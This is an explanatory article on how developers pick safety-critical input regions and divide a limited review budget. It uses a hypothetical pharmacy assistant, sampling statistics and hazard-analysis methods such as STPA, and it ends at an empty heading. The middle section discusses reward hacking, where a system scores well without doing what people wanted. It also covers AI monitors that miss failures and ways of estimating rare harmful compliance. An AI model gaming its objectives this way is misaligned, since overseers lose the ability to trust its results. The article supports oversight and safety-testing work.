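# Deciding in advance which regions of input space count as safety-critical

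## What is a safety-critical region of input space?

An AI system's *input space* is the set of all situations it can meet. A *safety-critical region* is a describable part of that space where a failure would do serious harm. Examples include questions to a medical chatbot about combining two sedatives, and a self-driving car's encounters with cyclists on unlit roads. Because developers cannot check everything, they give these regions more testing, human review or safeguards than the rest. They have to choose most of the regions before the system goes into use, when they have few or no failures to learn from. The vocabulary comes from both safety engineering and machine-learning research, which sometimes use the same word differently.

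A hypothetical pharmacy chain has an online assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines and reorders medicines that a doctor has already prescribed. The assistant can read a customer's medication record, place an order, and hand the conversation to a pharmacist. It holds 1,000,000 conversations a month, and the chain's staff have time to review 2,000 of them, or one in 500. Those reviews are part of the chain's *oversight budget*, the limited amount of testing, human review and monitoring that a developer can do.

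The health technology company Doctronic does something close to this in a Utah pilot that renews prescriptions with AI. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Reviewing every request is expensive. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company plans to check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

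### What counts as an input

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) represents a trained model as a function f: X → Y, where X is the input space and Y is the set of possible responses. For a simple image classifier, X is the set of images the camera can deliver. Each image is a complete input, because a classifier that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same image regardless of the images it saw before.

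A chatbot's input includes the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. "Can I take two?" means something different after a discussion of sleeping pills than after a discussion of paracetamol, so safety-critical regions have to be defined over the whole conversation.

The words may be the smaller part of the input to an agent, a system that uses software tools to act. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) assess each deployment, including its tools, access rights and surroundings, because agents, unlike chatbots, can change things in the world. The same product poses a different risk with live credentials than in a test environment with read-only access. They also sort an agent's possible actions into twelve classes, largely by how easily someone can undo them, from reading a file to moving money and creating further agents.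 On that scale alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, although access to sensitive data can change that ranking.

Suppose a pharmacy customer types "yes, the usual". If the assistant has just offered to repeat the shop's opening hours, little can go wrong. If it has just offered to place an order, and a hospital changed the customer's dose last week, it could send out the wrong medicine in response to the same message. The input therefore includes the pending action and the state of the customer's record as well as the message. This means a developer can enlarge the input space by connecting another tool, even if customers write nothing new. Hsu and colleagues hold that giving an agent a more consequential class of action voids an earlier assurance, so the agent needs a fresh assessment.

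### Regions and slices

Machine-learning papers usually call a region a *slice*. The Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* defines a slice as a set of data samples that share a characteristic, such as all photographs of vintage cars in a collection, and uses "subgroup" and "subpopulation" as near-synonyms.

*Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the idea its best-known formal treatment. Its leading example is driving data, in which cyclists are rare and missing one can be fatal. A developer notices that a car is failing to detect cyclists at night, examines the errors, and writes two short programs called slicing functions. One separates night from day by the brightness of the pixels, and the other runs an existing bicycle detector. Each returns 1 for an image inside the slice and 0 for an image outside it. Training then gives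 the model extra capacity for the marked images. The functions need not be perfectly accurate, which helps with slices that are hard to define, such as the paper's example of a yellow light at dusk.

They also built a small artificial dataset with two rare slices that followed a different rule from the rest. An ordinary network scored 96.56 overall on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, but only 52.94 and 68.75 on the two slices. The slice-aware version scored 97.92 overall, and 91.18 and 81.25 on the slices. Because the researchers designed the data to include these slices, the results aren't evidence of how common such slices are. They do show that a model can score well overall and still do poorly on a small region.

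Chen and colleagues define slices as "application-critical data subsets". Their examples include cyclists, where lives are at stake, and sentences phrased as questions, which matter to a company selling a dialogue product. They add that engineers typically identify slices by studying errors. "Critical" therefore covers harm, commercial importance and model weakness, and for safety purposes these need to be distinguished.

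### Losses and hazards

Safety engineers start from the harm. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a *loss* as any outcome that the people concerned will not accept, such as a death, an injury, or a leak of sensitive information. It defines a *hazard* as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough.

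If a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material, whether anyone dies depends on the wind and how close the nearest city is. Engineers control the release but not those conditions, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. A hazard must also be something worth preventing altogether. An aircraft in flight could crash, but "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because aircraft are meant to fly.

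The same test separates regions from hazards in the pharmacy example. A customer asking about two sedatives is a region rather than a hazard, because this is ordinary business that the chain doesn't want to stop. The hazard is that the assistant presents a dangerous combination as safe. The loss is the customer's death, which also requires that the customer takes both drugs and that nobody intervenes. A safety-critical region is thus the set of situations in which the system can enter a hazardous state that could lead to a grave loss.

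### Three meanings of "critical"

People call a region critical because failure there would be severe, because the model is weak there, or because the situation is common. These are separate quantities, and a little algebra shows how they fit together. Pai defines a model's probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that it gets wrong. Divide the inputs into regions that do not overlap, and the sum becomes:

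probability of failure = sum over regions of (share of inputs × failure rate)

To get from failure to *risk*, severity has to come in. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows standard safety practice and multiplies the probability of a hazard by its severity. The European Union's AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces it, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, which leaves the arithmetic open. If every failure within a region is about equally bad, the region's contribution is:

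risk = share of inputs × failure rate × severity

Each meaning of "critical" is one factor in that product. Here are three regions of the pharmacy assistant's input space, with invented figures. A wrong delivery date has a severity score of 1.

| Region | Conversations a month | Failure rate | Failures a month | Severity score | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 400,000 | 0.5% | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
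| Herbal supplements alongside a prescription | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Combining two sedatives | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 |

A team that ranks by frequency starts with order status and puts sedatives last. A team that ranks by weakness starts with supplements. Ranking by severity puts sedatives first, and so does ranking by the full product, but the product ranking depends on the severity score being right. If the score for sedatives were 100, their expected harm would drop to 4,000, well below supplements. The two regions would tie at a score of 250, and logs can't be used to determine whether a dangerous answer about sedatives is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong delivery date or 200 times.

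Failure rates are also uncertain, at least before launch. Khlaaf calls estimating them for AI systems an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Testers can also misjudge how often each kind of input occurs. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures would report 94% accuracy, while a tester with the proportions reversed would report 86% for the same classifier. At Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, its accuracy is 90.7%.

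Severity is usually the factor people can judge earliest, and established safety practice relies on it. Aviation sets the tolerable probability of a failure by how bad its effects would be. Pai gives the limit for a "minor" failure, one that might cause passengers some physical discomfort, as one in 1,000 flight hours, with lower limits for worse effects. In pharmacy, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *High-Alert Medications in Community/Ambulatory Care Settings* (2021) lists medicines that call for special safeguards, among them insulin, opioids and blood thinners. These drugs are listed because mistakes with them do more damage, though such mistakes "may or may not be more common" than with other drugs.

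"Safety-critical" properly refers to severity, then. Weakness and frequency still matter, since they help decide how much of the budget each severe region gets.

### Regions named in advance and regions found from errors

A developer could adopt the ISMP list as a set of regions before the assistant had answered anyone, whereas the night-time cyclists were identified from mistakes the model had already made.

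A model's errors can reveal safety-critical regions that nobody would have thought to name. The Stanford AI Lab describes models that were trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but came to rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors typically insert as treatment. The models therefore often missed collapsed lungs in X-rays without a drain, where a miss could be life-threatening. Someone listing dangers in advance would be unlikely to include patients without a chest drain, and many X-ray collections do not record who has one.

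Knowing where a model makes errors is not enough to judge which errors matter. The same lab used software that automatically searches for weak regions to examine a widely used image classifier, which appeared to struggle with racing cars and with photographs taken inside cars. The lab remarks that a self-driving company such as Waymo may not care about car interiors, while a sports broadcaster would care a great deal about racing cars. Relying on errors also means waiting until they happen and someone notices them, which is a poor way to discover a rare situation with a fatal outcome.

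In practice the two sources mix. ISMP compiled its list from reports of harmful errors, the research literature, and surveys of pharmacists and other experts, so a region one developer names in advance may well be one that somebody else discovered through a harmful error.

### The operational design domain

Before ranking regions, a developer needs to say what the system is for. Engineers of automated vehicles do this with an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and time of day, under which a system is meant to work. Khlaaf notes that a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

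Khlaaf wants developers of general AI models to adopt the practice, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf argues that a model without a stated domain has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risks, and that aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs rather than a "generic" vehicle. For chatbots, *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) usefully separates assumptions about the setting from the declared range of acceptable behaviour. For the pharmacy assistant, "Customers ask about their own medicines" would be an assumption about the setting, while "It does not diagnose" would be part of the range of behaviour.

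Authors disagree about how the domain relates to the input space. Pai treats it as a description of the input space itself. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) draws it as one area inside a larger input space, separate from both the training data and the inputs that the model handles acceptably. The second view suits a public service better, because customers can type whatever they like. It also shows that a model can fail on an input well inside its domain, and that leaving the domain does not always cause harm.

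A developer can exclude a dangerous region from the domain instead of monitoring it closely. Doctronic's system may not issue new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company restricted it to 191 common medicines and excluded all injectables for safety, though it hopes to add some later. Such an exclusion only works if the system detects when it applies. Hsu and colleagues therefore expect an agent to recognise a request outside its domain and then halt, refuse or pass it to a person.

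Dario and colleagues observe that developers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write down a full specification of the task, and it is hard to write down the domain for the same reason. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) says that operational design domains "necessarily remain approximations" of real conditions. For example, a parent who logs in to the pharmacy with an adult account and asks about the dose of a common painkiller looks like any other customer. If the painkiller is for a four-year-old, the assumption that customers ask about their own medicines is false, and an answer that is correct for an adult could poison the child.

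## Why not oversee all inputs equally?

The pharmacy chain could choose its 2,000 reviews at random, giving every conversation the same one-in-500 chance of being checked. This needs no list of dangerous regions and treats every customer alike, but a random sample contains almost no conversations from a rare region, however dangerous that region is.

Suppose parents asking about a child's dose account for 0.05% of conversations, or 500 a month, and the assistant gives a dangerous answer in 2% of them, or 10 a month. A random sample of 2,000 conversations from that month will contain, on average, one of the 500, so reviewers have about a 2% chance each month of seeing a dangerous answer. They should expect to wait about four years to see one, and the assistant will give some 500 dangerous answers in that time. A parent might well complain sooner, but probably because a child had already been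 harmed.

If the staff instead aim 300 reviews at children's doses, they can expect to find six of the ten failures in the first month. The chance that they find none is less than one in 10,000.

### What a clean sample rules out

In most months the random reviewers would see nothing wrong with children's doses, which might reassure the chain. Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how much reassurance a clean sample gives. If n randomly chosen trials produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

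The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate could be before a clean sample became a surprise. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 2,000 clean reviews the limit is 0.15%, or up to 1,500 failures a month across a million conversations. Only 500 of those conversations involve children's doses, so the assistant could answer every one of those parents wrongly while the chain's reviews found no failures that month. A random sample of 2,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of the 500 conversations.

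With 300 clean reviews inside the region, the limit is 1%, or about five conversations a month. To collect 300 conversations about children's doses by random sampling, the staff would have to read roughly 600,000 conversations, 300 times their budget.

Aimed reviews have limits too. To show that the assistant fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of these questions, the chain would need 30,000 trials without a failure. At 500 conversations a month, that would take five years, with a pharmacist reading every conversation. Testers can write their own questions, and before launch they mostly have to. But the rule of three then limits the failure rate only for the testers' questions, which may be quite different from what parents type.

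### Dividing the reviews

Survey statisticians have a standard rule for this problem, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. They sample each region, or *stratum*, in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. For pass-or-fail reviews, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the region's failure rate. If every review takes the same effort, this rule gives the most precise estimate of the total number of failures.

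The chain cares about harm more than about the number of failures, so it should multiply by severity as well:

reviews for a region ∝ conversations × severity × √(p(1 − p))

The formula is based on diminishing returns: the tenth review of a region reduces the uncertainty more than the thousandth does. Reviews are best divided so that an extra one would be worth the same in every region. Otherwise, the chain could gain by moving a review to a region where it would be worth more.

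The table below applies both versions to 2,000 reviews. It uses the invented figures from before, with the same severity for children's doses and sedatives, and a last row for all other conversations.

| Region | Conversations a month | Failure rate | Severity score | Random sample | Neyman's rule | With severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 400,000 | 0.5% | 1 | 800 | 749 | 126 |
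| Herbal supplements alongside a prescription | 20,000 | 10% | 5 | 40 | 159 | 134 |
| Combining two sedatives | 2,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 4 | 7 | 1,247 |
| Children's doses | 500 | 2% | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 312 |
| Everything else | 577,500 | 0.5% | 1 | 1,155 | 1,082 | 181 |

Neyman's rule alone raises the number of reviews for children's doses only from one to two. Nearly all of the increase comes from the severity scores, which are judgements. The division is fairly robust to a bad score. If the chain lowers both scores of 1,000 to 100, children's doses still get about 105 reviews. The division is even less sensitive to errors in the failure rates, which nobody knows before launch. If the chain assumes the same failure rate everywhere, children's doses get 280 reviews instead of 312.

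If the chain believes a region is perfect, then p = 0 and the region gets no reviews, so nobody will find out if the belief is wrong. A sensible plan therefore gives every region a minimum number of reviews. When the chain reports an overall failure rate, it must also weight each region by its true share of inputs. Otherwise the regions it reviews most will skew the rate, as too many cat pictures did for the tester.

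The formula is for measuring harm. If the staff could instead intercept bad answers before customers acted on them, they would do better to put every review where the expected harm per conversation is highest. They would review all 500 conversations about children's doses and 1,500 of the 2,000 about sedatives, which would catch about 40 of the 50 dangerous answers a month but leave the other 998,000 conversations unwatched. Some random reviews are worth keeping, because they might reveal kinds of failure that nobody listed and because failures can move to wherever nobody is measuring.

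A second AI model could review all 1,000,000 conversations, but staff would still have to decide which of the flagged ones to open first. If the AI reviewer wrongly flags 1% of sound conversations, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms a month, and the staff can check only a fifth of those. The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the assistant, especially if both run on the same underlying model.

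### A lower bound on blind sampling

The argument so far depends on invented figures for one pharmacy. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) uses theorems to argue for the same conclusion in general.

Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, treats alignment as a problem of agreement. N parties, some human and some AI, try to agree about M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective has D possible *states*, and a function scores each state from 0 to 1. For a chatbot, a state would be a whole conversation together with a record of what its tools did. Each party starts with its own beliefs about how likely the states are and its own partial information about which one is true. The parties then exchange messages, such as ratings or safety flags, and revise their beliefs. They agree when, for every pair of parties and every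 objective, the pair's expected scores differ by at most a tolerance ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

The basic version of the model deliberately assumes favorable conditions, in which the parties are fully rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact. If agreement takes a lot of communication even then, Nayebi reasons, it can only be harder for real people and real models. In the worst case, the parties must exchange at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits. The N² factor arises because every pair has to agree, and the M factor because each added objective requires more communication.

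Proposition 5, which bears on rare regions, concerns parties with limited computing power who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. In the simplest case, the distance between two parties' starting beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each state. Nayebi shows that for any such sampling procedure, there is a case in which this distance is at least ν and the procedure needs at least on the order of 1/ν samples before the parties exchange their first message.

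Suppose the chain's head pharmacist believes that 0.05% of conversations concern a child, while the assistant's model assigns this zero probability and classifies those conversations as ordinary adult ones. The two then differ by 0.05% on both children and adults, so ν is 0.001 and 1/ν is 1,000. That is close to the average of 2,000 random reviews needed to find one such conversation. The proposition uses essentially the same arithmetic for a setting where the parties must find the disagreement before they can resolve it.

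The number of samples needed grows quickly as the disputed state gets rarer. Nayebi constructs a "needle" case in which ν is about e^(−D), where D is the number of states, so the number of samples grows exponentially with D. With 20 states, it is on the order of 485 million.

From this Nayebi concludes that *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable" when the state space is large. Nayebi recommends that developers stop aiming for uniform coverage and concentrate on "safety-critical slices". They should search those slices for inputs that make the system fail, use fewer objectives, and give each slice its own tolerances ε and δ. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi repeated the advice and favoured testing the slices through multi-turn exchanges over one-off ratings.

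The separate tolerances are the most useful part for the pharmacy. Scores run from 0 to 1 and the agreement test compares averages, so if children's doses come up in 0.05% of conversations, they can shift an average by at most 0.0005. With an overall tolerance of 0.01, the assistant could be completely wrong about those doses and still pass the agreement test with the pharmacist. It would fail if the same tolerance were applied to children's doses alone.

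### How much the theorem proves

"Globally inevitable" is stronger than the proof supports. Proposition 5 establishes that every sampling procedure of this type has some bad case, but not how often developers meet one. The exponential growth comes from the choice of needle. If the 20 states were equally likely and the parties disagreed about only one of them, ν would be about 0.1 and the bound would be on the order of 10 samples instead of 485 million. Under these conditions, the bound grows in proportion to D. Blind sampling would still be hopeless, since the number of possible conversations is astronomical, but proportional growth is a much weaker claim than exponential growth. Failing to sample a state also doesn't necessarily lead to reward hacking, because a system may behave well in a situation that nobody checked.

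Nayebi also rests the claim on Proposition 3, which covers parties with unlimited computing power and a broad class of procedures. In the worst case, these procedures require at least on the order of M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits. The state space affects this bound only through Dν, which is large when the parties disagree substantially and there are many states. For a needle, ν is so small that Dν is almost zero, so the argument about rare events depends on Proposition 5.

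Another of Nayebi's figures is an upper bound on the steps two parties need to reach agreement. If they share the same starting beliefs and set very loose tolerances, the bound is a number about 19 trillion digits long, far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. It guarantees that one particular procedure will finish within that many steps, but it is not evidence that agreement requires anywhere near that many.

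A more basic objection is that models generalise. In a worst-case construction, the score of one state may be unrelated to the score of the next, but real regions have more structure. A model that has learned why children need smaller doses can often apply the lesson to a medicine it has never seen in a question about children's doses. Nayebi accepts that structure matters, and warns of exponential overhead when procedures "cannot exploit additional structure or restrict the task state space".

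Researchers already use knowledge of where failures are more common to measure rare ones. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* uses a less safety-trained version of the model being tested, which AI companies usually have and in which harmful behaviour is common. The method blends the two versions' scores for each possible next word. The researchers measure how often the blend complies with harmful requests at settings where it does so frequently, then extend the trend to the safer model. This took 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tests importance sampling, in which the tester draws inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate for that selection.

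These methods weaken the case against sampling, but not enough to justify uniform review. Even if a thirtyfold reduction carried over to the pharmacy, the 600,000 random readings would fall only to 20,000, still ten times the budget. The tester also has to know which rare behaviour to count. Nor can developers assume that a model will generalise. The ordinary network in Chen and colleagues' experiment performed well overall but not on the rare slices, where a different rule applied.

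When a summary of the work appeared online, one reader said the next question was where developers could make D small in practice, and suggested describing states by the few underlying facts that matter. Nayebi agreed. For children's doses, those facts might be the medicine, the child's age and weight, and whatever else the child is taking. A tester can cover combinations of these far more easily than every way a parent might phrase the question.

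The same reader thought that a system has fewer relevant states if it follows rules about its next action instead of predicting long-run consequences. Nayebi replied that the main safety objectives in a companion paper are already single-step tests of this kind. The reader accepted the mathematics but said the challenge was getting an actual AI to behave that way. The pharmacy could apply the idea outside the model, for instance by using ordinary software to block any repeat order whose dose has changed since the last one.

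Another reader brought up *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The reader suggested that a model might learn most of what people value from that text, so developers would only need to point it to the right part of what it has learned. Nayebi answered that pointing to the right part requires resolving the same ambiguity, so the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader agreed, but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text carry about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to get than others.

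That exchange was about the number of objectives, but the reasoning also applies to states. The reader seems to be right about cost, because the lower bound is on the total information needed, and some of that can come from sources other than expensive human reviewers. For example, training on many dosing guides gives a model a lot of information about children's doses, though it can't reveal that the customer on this adult account is asking on behalf of a four-year-old.

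### Someone still has to find the region

Nayebi advises focusing on safety-critical slices but does not prove that developers can identify them. Proposition 5 counts *unconditional* samples, meaning draws from the whole space. Reviewers who can sample directly from conversations about children's doses don't need that many, but they can do this only after someone has named the region, as someone had before the 300 targeted reviews. If the chain had to find the region by random sampling, staff would again have to read about 2,000 conversations for each one that mattered.

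The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) offers a way to measure how much it helps to know the region. In its setup, a developer trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and those choices are systematically biased in a rare set of contexts. The developer has to tell two possible worlds apart. For example, people in those contexts might prefer the better answer 60% of the time in one world and only 40% in the other. Comparisons from other contexts carry no information about which world it is.

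Gaikwad then supposes that a perfect flag marks the rare contexts. By the paper's formula, about 115 flagged comparisons are enough to reduce the expected loss to a tenth of what is at stake. If the contexts make up 0.05% of traffic, the developer has to screen about 230,000 conversations to collect them. That number grows as the contexts get rarer, in the same way as the minimum without a flag, but the flag moves most of the work from people to software. A program can easily screen 230,000 conversations, and people need to judge only the 115 it picks out.

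That is a large saving, but Gaikwad assumes the flag exists and doesn't show how to build one. The paper describes simulations in which a small audited set of examples would train the flag, but whoever audited that set would already need to recognise the rare contexts. If the flag catches only half of the relevant contexts, the developer must screen twice as many conversations as with a perfect one.

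For the pharmacy, the larger problem is that the missed half would include the parent who uses an adult account and never mentions a child. A search for phrases such as "my daughter" would find many questions about children's doses, but not that parent's. Reviewing more of the flagged conversations would not help, because this conversation would not be among them. To think of that case before launch, someone has to start from how a medicine could reach the wrong person and work back to the input the assistant would receive.

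## How does hazard analysis find critical regions?

Hazard analysis starts with a harm and works backwards through its causes. Suppose the child of the parent with the adult account has been poisoned. The child swallowed an adult dose, which the parent gave because the assistant had stated it. The assistant stated it because it treated the account holder as the patient, and nothing in the conversation showed otherwise. Questions about doses where nobody has established who will take the medicine are therefore a critical region, and a team could define it before launch without any logs.

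Safety engineers call this reasoning *hazard analysis*, and of their systematic methods, the *fault tree* is closest to the example. The engineer puts a dangerous event at the top, writes the events that could cause it underneath, joins them with AND or OR, and continues down to observable conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for a car that parks itself. They started from a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object and worked down to conditions such as fog, poor light, a low sun and the car's speed. They then put numbers on these conditions, defining the thickest band of fog, for example, as visibility below 60 metres. Testers can reproduce that fog in a simulator, which they could not do with a description like "danger of collision".

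### Failure modes and guide words

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from the part to the harm. A team lists the system's parts, the ways each could fail and the effects of each failure. It then gives every failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the failure happens, and detection is how likely existing checks are to miss it. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three scores and starts with the failure that has the highest product.

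The detection score is a useful addition to the risk formula given earlier, because a mistake that a pharmacist will catch matters less than one that nobody will see. But a scale that stops at 10 can't represent one harm being 1,000 times worse than another, so common nuisances can tie with rare deaths. For example, "The assistant orders an outdated dose" might score 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, while "The assistant gives a wrong delivery date" might score 3, 9 and 8. Both multiply to 216. A sensible team therefore looks at every failure with a high severity score, whatever the product of its three scores.

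A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, uses a fixed list of guide words: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse", "other than", and often "early" and "late". The team applies each word to each thing the system is meant to do. For "order the prescribed dose", they would consider a missing order, too large a dose, an extra medicine, or a different medicine. The list helps them find failures beyond those they remember. They still have to work out the conditions in which each failure could occur, and those conditions define a candidate region.

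FMEA covers failures of parts, and HAZOP covers departures from what the designers intended. Some accidents involve neither. The *STPA Handbook* describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. Its leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which engineers expected but the software's requirements left out. The software treated the signals as a sign of landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had broken. The pharmacy assistant could do harm in the same way by reordering exactly what is on a customer's out-of-date record.

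### Losses, hazards and the control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant to catch accidents of this kind. The analyst starts with the losses and hazards, as defined earlier. The *STPA Handbook* advises keeping to about seven to ten hazards, since gaps are harder to spot in a longer list. It also warns against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the analyst should name the condition that makes the system unsafe.

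For the assistant's power to place repeat orders, three hazards will do:

- A customer receives a medicine or dose that is wrong for them now.
- A customer runs out of a medicine that they cannot safely stop.
- A customer's medicines or health information reach someone else.

The first two could end in injury or death, and the third could also expose private information.

The analyst then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who can command what and what information comes back. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The pharmacist sits above the assistant, which sits above the dispensing system and sends it the command "place a repeat order". The medication record, stock levels and delivery status come back up. Every controller, human or machine, has a *process model*, its current picture of whatever it controls. The assistant's process model includes which medicines the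 customer takes, at what dose, and when the last order went out.

Drawing the diagram can expose a problem by itself. Hospital doctors can change a customer's dose, so there should be an arrow from the hospital to the medication record. But perhaps the hospital instead writes to the family doctor, who updates the prescription two weeks later. For those two weeks, the assistant and the pharmacist both use an outdated dose.

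### Four ways a reorder can do harm

The next step is to look for situations in which each command would lead to a hazard. STPA calls the result an *unsafe control action*, and it comes in four forms: the controller doesn't give the command when it is needed, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. Every entry must include a *context*, the circumstances in which the action is dangerous, because a command such as placing a repeat order isn't always dangerous. Since the input space includes the state of the world the system acts on, each context describes a region of that space.

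| Form | Context that makes it dangerous | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The customer relies on insulin and has almost run out | Running out |
| Given wrongly | A doctor has changed the dose or stopped the medicine since the last order | Wrong medicine or dose |
| Given wrongly | The customer has started another medicine that clashes with this one | Wrong medicine or dose |
| Given wrongly | The customer has moved, and the old address is still on file | Reaching someone else |
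| Wrong time or order | The customer's last supply of a sedative arrived three days ago | Wrong medicine or dose |
| Wrong time or order | The pharmacist is still checking a change to the prescription | Wrong medicine or dose |
| Wrong duration | A short course has ended but automatic refills continue | Wrong medicine or dose |

A single order has no duration, so the last row applies only if the chain offers automatic refills.

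These regions differ from the earlier ones, which were mostly topics, such as sedatives or children's doses. A team that sorted conversations by topic would probably file "yes, the usual" under routine refills, whichever row of the table it fell into. People reviewing transcripts could also easily miss the insulin row, because an assistant that misunderstands a request and orders nothing gives no alarming answer for them to notice.

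The *STPA Handbook* requires the context to describe what is actually true, not what the controller believes, so the row must read "a doctor has changed the dose" whether or not the record shows it. The handbook also doesn't allow analysts to delete a row because a safeguard exists. Even if a pharmacist at the chain checks every order, the pharmacist reads the same outdated record.

### How the unsafe action comes about

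In the last step the analyst writes *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might take the unsafe action or why a safe command might not have its intended effect. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, sort them into four kinds, all of which could happen after a change of dose:

- The assistant behaves wrongly: it sees the new dose but orders the old one because the customer asked for "the usual".
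- The feedback is wrong or missing: the record still shows the old dose.
- The command doesn't arrive: the assistant corrects an order, but the dispensing system never receives the correction.
- The controlled system behaves wrongly: the dispensing system gets the right order and packs the wrong strength.

Testers who only send the assistant messages could find only the first of these. To test the second, they would need a customer whose record is out of date, and even a perfect model might fail because nothing in its input shows that the record is wrong. The chain might do better to spend its money on getting hospital changes into the record sooner.

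The same procedure identifies the case of the parent with the adult account. The action is "state a dose", the assistant gives it wrongly, and the context is that a child will take the medicine. The loss scenario is missing feedback, since the assistant doesn't know who the patient is, though it could ask.

### Known and unknown situations

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes two complementary car safety standards. The older one, ISO 26262, deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics depart from their specified behaviour. ISO 21448, which covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), deals with weaknesses in the design or specification itself, which can make a system do harm even when it works as designed.

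*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a car whose cruise control uses a radar with a field of view too narrow for bends. The weakness is always there, but it becomes dangerous when a slower car is ahead on a curved road. The standard calls such circumstances a *triggering condition*, which plays much the same part as the context in STPA. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), researchers combined the two methods, using STPA to search for triggering conditions, and produced 103 scenarios. They kept 55 after removing the others, mainly hardware and network failures, which the older standard covers.

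ISO 21448 sorts situations into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. When an engineer discovers a hazardous situation, it moves from unknown to known, and once the engineer has dealt with it, it moves from hazardous to safe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) applies this process using simulated layouts that make navigation software break its safety limits. In the pharmacy example, the case of the parent with the adult account became known when somebody thought of it, and it will become safe if the assistant reliably asks who the medicine is for.

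According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), engineers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known hazardous situations. For unknown ones, they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. The standard suggests 16 methods for this, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). The pharmacy's random reviews could be used to test for unknown hazardous situations, within the limits of the rule of three.

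Reichenbächer and colleagues also warn that estimates of how often a dangerous situation arises can be wrong because triggering conditions are generally not independent of the situations in which they cause harm. Say 50,000 of the pharmacy's monthly conversations end in a repeat order, and 0.2% of customers have recently had a dose changed elsewhere. Multiplying these figures gives 100 risky orders a month. But people who have just left hospital may well need their medicines more urgently. If they order four times as often as everyone else, the true number is nearly 400.

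The standard also requires the developer to draw up a plan, before release, for monitoring vehicles on the road. Such monitoring can record, for example, when a driver unexpectedly takes over from an automated car. The pharmacy could likewise log every time a pharmacist reverses the assistant's order and check whether the reason is on its list.

### Evidence from practice

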